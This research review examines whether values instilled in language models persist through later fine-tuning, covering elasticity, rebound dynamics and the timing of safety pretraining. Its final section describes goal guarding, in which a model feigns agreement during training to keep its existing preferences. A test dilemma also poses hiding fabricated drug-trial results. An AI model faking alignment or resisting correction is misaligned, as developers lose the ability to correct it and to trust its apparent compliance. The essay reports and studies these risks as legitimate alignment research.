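### The elasticity hypothesis

If a commitment comes from a small amount of training late in the process, the much larger body of earlier text might pull the model back towards its previous behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. It has two parts: a pretrained model resists learning new behaviour, and after learning it, the model rebounds towards the old behaviour when disturbed by further training.

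Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend) and a still smaller one D₃ (the disturbance). A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits, so they use compression to measure how well the model fits each dataset. As D₃ grows,

loss of fit to D₂ ≈ k × loss of fit to D₁, where k = (size of D₁) / (size of D₂)

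Here, ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small disturbance damages the alignment roughly 1,000 times as fast as it damages what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is the weaker spring, so the same force stretches it further.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved three versions of each model along the way. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training loss was lower going back than going forward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, it was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. But the smallest gap was only 0.0002, and loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the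 earlier versions wrote simpler answers, those would be easier for any model to learn.

In a test of rebound, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started out more positive, but after a small number of negative reviews they became more negative than models trained on fewer positive ones. Positivity dropped quickly at first and then more slowly. Conversations labelled safe and unsafe gave a similar pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

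Repetition in the training data generally makes a fact harder to override, which by analogy would suggest the opposite. But most of that evidence comes from experiments that put contradicting documents in the prompt, whereas Ji and colleagues changed the model's weights.

### Objections to a law of data volume

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and it has no term for that order. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of the theory. They add that they have not tested elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

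The film reviews are also an imperfect test, because negative reviews teach a model to be negative, which is different from letting it return to its pretrained behaviour.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound without any reference to the amount of pretraining data. Let p be the probability that a model gives an aligned reply. In the simplest version of their theory, a training step changes p by an amount proportional to

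p(1 − p) × [D − pA + (1 − p)B]

D is positive if the new training text resembles the model's aligned replies more than its other replies, and negative if it resembles the other replies more. A and B measure how narrow the model's ranges of aligned and non-aligned replies are, respectively. Each is 1 if the model always gives the same reply of that kind and close to 0 if it spreads its probability over many.

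Suppose that D is zero and that A and B are both 0.5. The term in square brackets, which gives the relative change in log-odds, is then −0.4 for a model with p at 90% and −0.2 for one at 70%. The stronger commitment therefore loses twice as much in log-odds. But the change in probability is this term multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in the first case and 0.21 in the second, so the stronger commitment loses slightly less in probability. As with facts, the choice of scale can determine whether a firm commitment looks more or less fragile.

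The pull works in both directions, so a badly behaved model would also rebound towards better behaviour. This account could explain why the models with the most positive training fell fastest, since that training raised p and may have narrowed the range of their replies, but it doesn't directly explain why more pretraining speeds up the fall. It also assumes that the influence of one training example on other replies stays roughly stable, which is most plausible over short periods of fine-tuning.

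The theory predicts that old training leaves a trace even after the behaviour has faded. In the experiments, models relearned a faded behaviour faster than they had first learned it.

### Early and late training on values

To separate timing from quantity, a researcher has to give models the same text at different stages. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) did this with short first-person comments that judge a pretraining document by a constitution, a written list of principles. A language model wrote comments for about 10% of the documents. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another was trained on the same comments only in midtraining, the final stage of pretraining. Both then had identical post-training.

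The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The early model chose the misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than the late one and scored 14 points higher on hard questions about the constitution. The gaps were about 4 and 7 points with a smaller model and a fifth as much pretraining. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late one favoured learning and creativity.

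They then trained the models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. This weakened every model's values, but models that had learned the values early still held them more strongly than the others. Early training did not clearly protect another commitment, refusing harmful requests. Ordinary training can therefore weaken a commitment without contradicting it, but mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry material largely restored both the values and the refusals.

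The early start gave an advantage on the dilemmas only when the post-training examples matched the style and values of the comments.

Timing mattered much less in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. They wrote documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations and made them about 1% of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Before post-training, the documents cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rate was 9% for the model trained on the documents and 34% for the model trained without them. In a separate comparison of timing, the rate was 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when about a tenth as many were added at the very end.

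Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity directly by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same as after post-training. This is evidence against a general tendency to revert, but the tests were also multiple-choice, so practice with that format may have helped preserve the answers.

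Adding safety text earlier in pretraining doesn't always make a model safer after fine-tuning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began adding safety-related text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never added it, and later fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the model that began at 20% was the safest afterwards. A law based only on the amount of data would not predict this, because the model that began at 0% had seen more safety text. With a method that uses special tags to discard risky continuations, the earliest start worked best.

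The least durable effect came from a small set of documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught compassion for animals to two versions of an already post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one on about 2,500 documents and the other on a similar number of questions and answers. The table shows both versions' scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, before and after further training on unrelated instructions.

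| Training on compassion | At first | After 2,500 unrelated examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens on the topic, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the end. The scores in the second row rose without further training on animals, so the test partly measures a general ability to answer questions.

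Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains why their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues, who added documents before post-training. But in another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a model without post-training, and supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced its compassion scores too. The amount of text could also explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of documents and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million.

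Even hundreds of millions of tokens may have little effect outside the situations they describe. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment with 340 million tokens of the documents by Tice and colleagues. The researchers trained one model on the stories of good behaviour, another on stories of bad behaviour and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning-focused post-training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

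On the original study's multiple-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected order, but by less than in that study. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the good and bad stories did not differ consistently in their effects. The model trained on bad stories did better in one test of concern for human well-being. Both sets of stories improved some results, perhaps because they made the whole subject more salient. The model was about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, larger than the other models discussed here, but the experiment did not test documents from the start of pretraining.

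Late training can also set values quickly. Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during post-training. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of that training. Training on another set of instructions made the same model more supportive of immigration instead.

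Training on people's preferences between pairs of replies then usually changed these stances much less. The preferred and rejected replies mostly expressed similar values, so there was little pressure to change, and the small changes don't by themselves show resistance. When the researchers built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training changed the models' stances.

### Frequency and confidence

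None of these studies measures a model's confidence in a commitment and tests whether it predicts how long the commitment lasts. The closest is the theory by Huang, Chen and Dong, in which the factor p(1 − p) makes a behaviour's probability change most slowly when the behaviour is nearly certain. But this factor is part of a derivation, and they tested the effect of narrow replies, not whether commitments with a higher starting probability last longer.

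The data for such a test may already exist, since Minder and colleagues determined the model's choice in each dilemma from the probabilities it assigned to the options. A researcher could sort the dilemmas by the probability the model gave the aligned choice before the chemistry training, then compare how much the log-odds changed. As with implanted facts, the comparison would need repeated measurements to rule out regression towards the mean.

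There is slightly more evidence about frequency. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then tested whether the model still cited it. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining cited the removed article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model trained without comments never cited it. The model with comments still cited four of the five articles tested, and the one it never cited was very rare in the pretraining comments. This is consistent with an effect of frequency, but the evidence comes from a single article, and the test didn't measure whether the model followed the principles it cited.

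A model is less likely to abandon a fact when it has learned it from varied text and when its related answers agree with it. By analogy, the same may be true of values. Under pressure from users, post-training might matter more than either factor, since the commercial models in *SPINE* rejected stereotypes for longer than they defended facts.

### Firmness and correctability

One view is that developers should make a model's honesty and safety rules as firm as they can, because a commitment that fades easily is of little use. Training a model on chemistry should not make it less truthful, and neither should a user who keeps objecting. Companies also often fine-tune a model for their own products, and their customers need it to stay honest afterward.

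But developers can also instil the wrong rule. Suppose they train a model never to discuss drug doses, then learn that it withholds them from nurses in an emergency. The firmer the rule, the more training they may need to correct it, and the old behaviour could return quickly if later data encouraged it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also warn that methods for instilling good values can instil bad ones.

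Documents used to instill values are more expensive to revise if they are included early in training. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000, to train from scratch, and commercial models cost far more. They see late training as having an advantage because developers can revise the documents without repeating the whole run.

A model might also work against the correction. Tice and colleagues discuss goal guarding, in which a model recognises that it is in training and feigns agreement to preserve its existing preferences, so the correction only appears to succeed. They suggest that good values from pretraining could reduce this risk, because a model that enters post-training close to the intended values may be less likely to acquire a bad goal and guard it. They did not test this, and the argument is less reassuring if the early values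 are mistaken.

Making a model firm conflicts most with keeping it correctable if a model that resists users always resists developers too. With facts, a model can resist users without resisting developers, since editing the model can overwrite an answer that a user's objection would not change. If values and rules behave the same way, developers could make a model firm in conversation and still retrain it.

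How easily a model can be corrected also depends on which commitments it holds firmly. In one test question, Tice and colleagues ask what a model would do if it were designing its successor. The aligned choice is to give the successor the goals its developers specified, even if the model's own preferences are not passed on. A model that held firmly to that commitment should be easier to correct. It would still have to distinguish its developers from a user who claims to speak for them, and the commitment would not protect against developers who were wrong.

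None of these studies tests whether making a model firmer with users also makes it harder to retrain. Researchers could test this directly by instilling one sound rule and one deliberately mistaken rule, each at several strengths. They could then measure how long the model keeps following each rule when a user objects, and how many training examples it takes to replace the rule.
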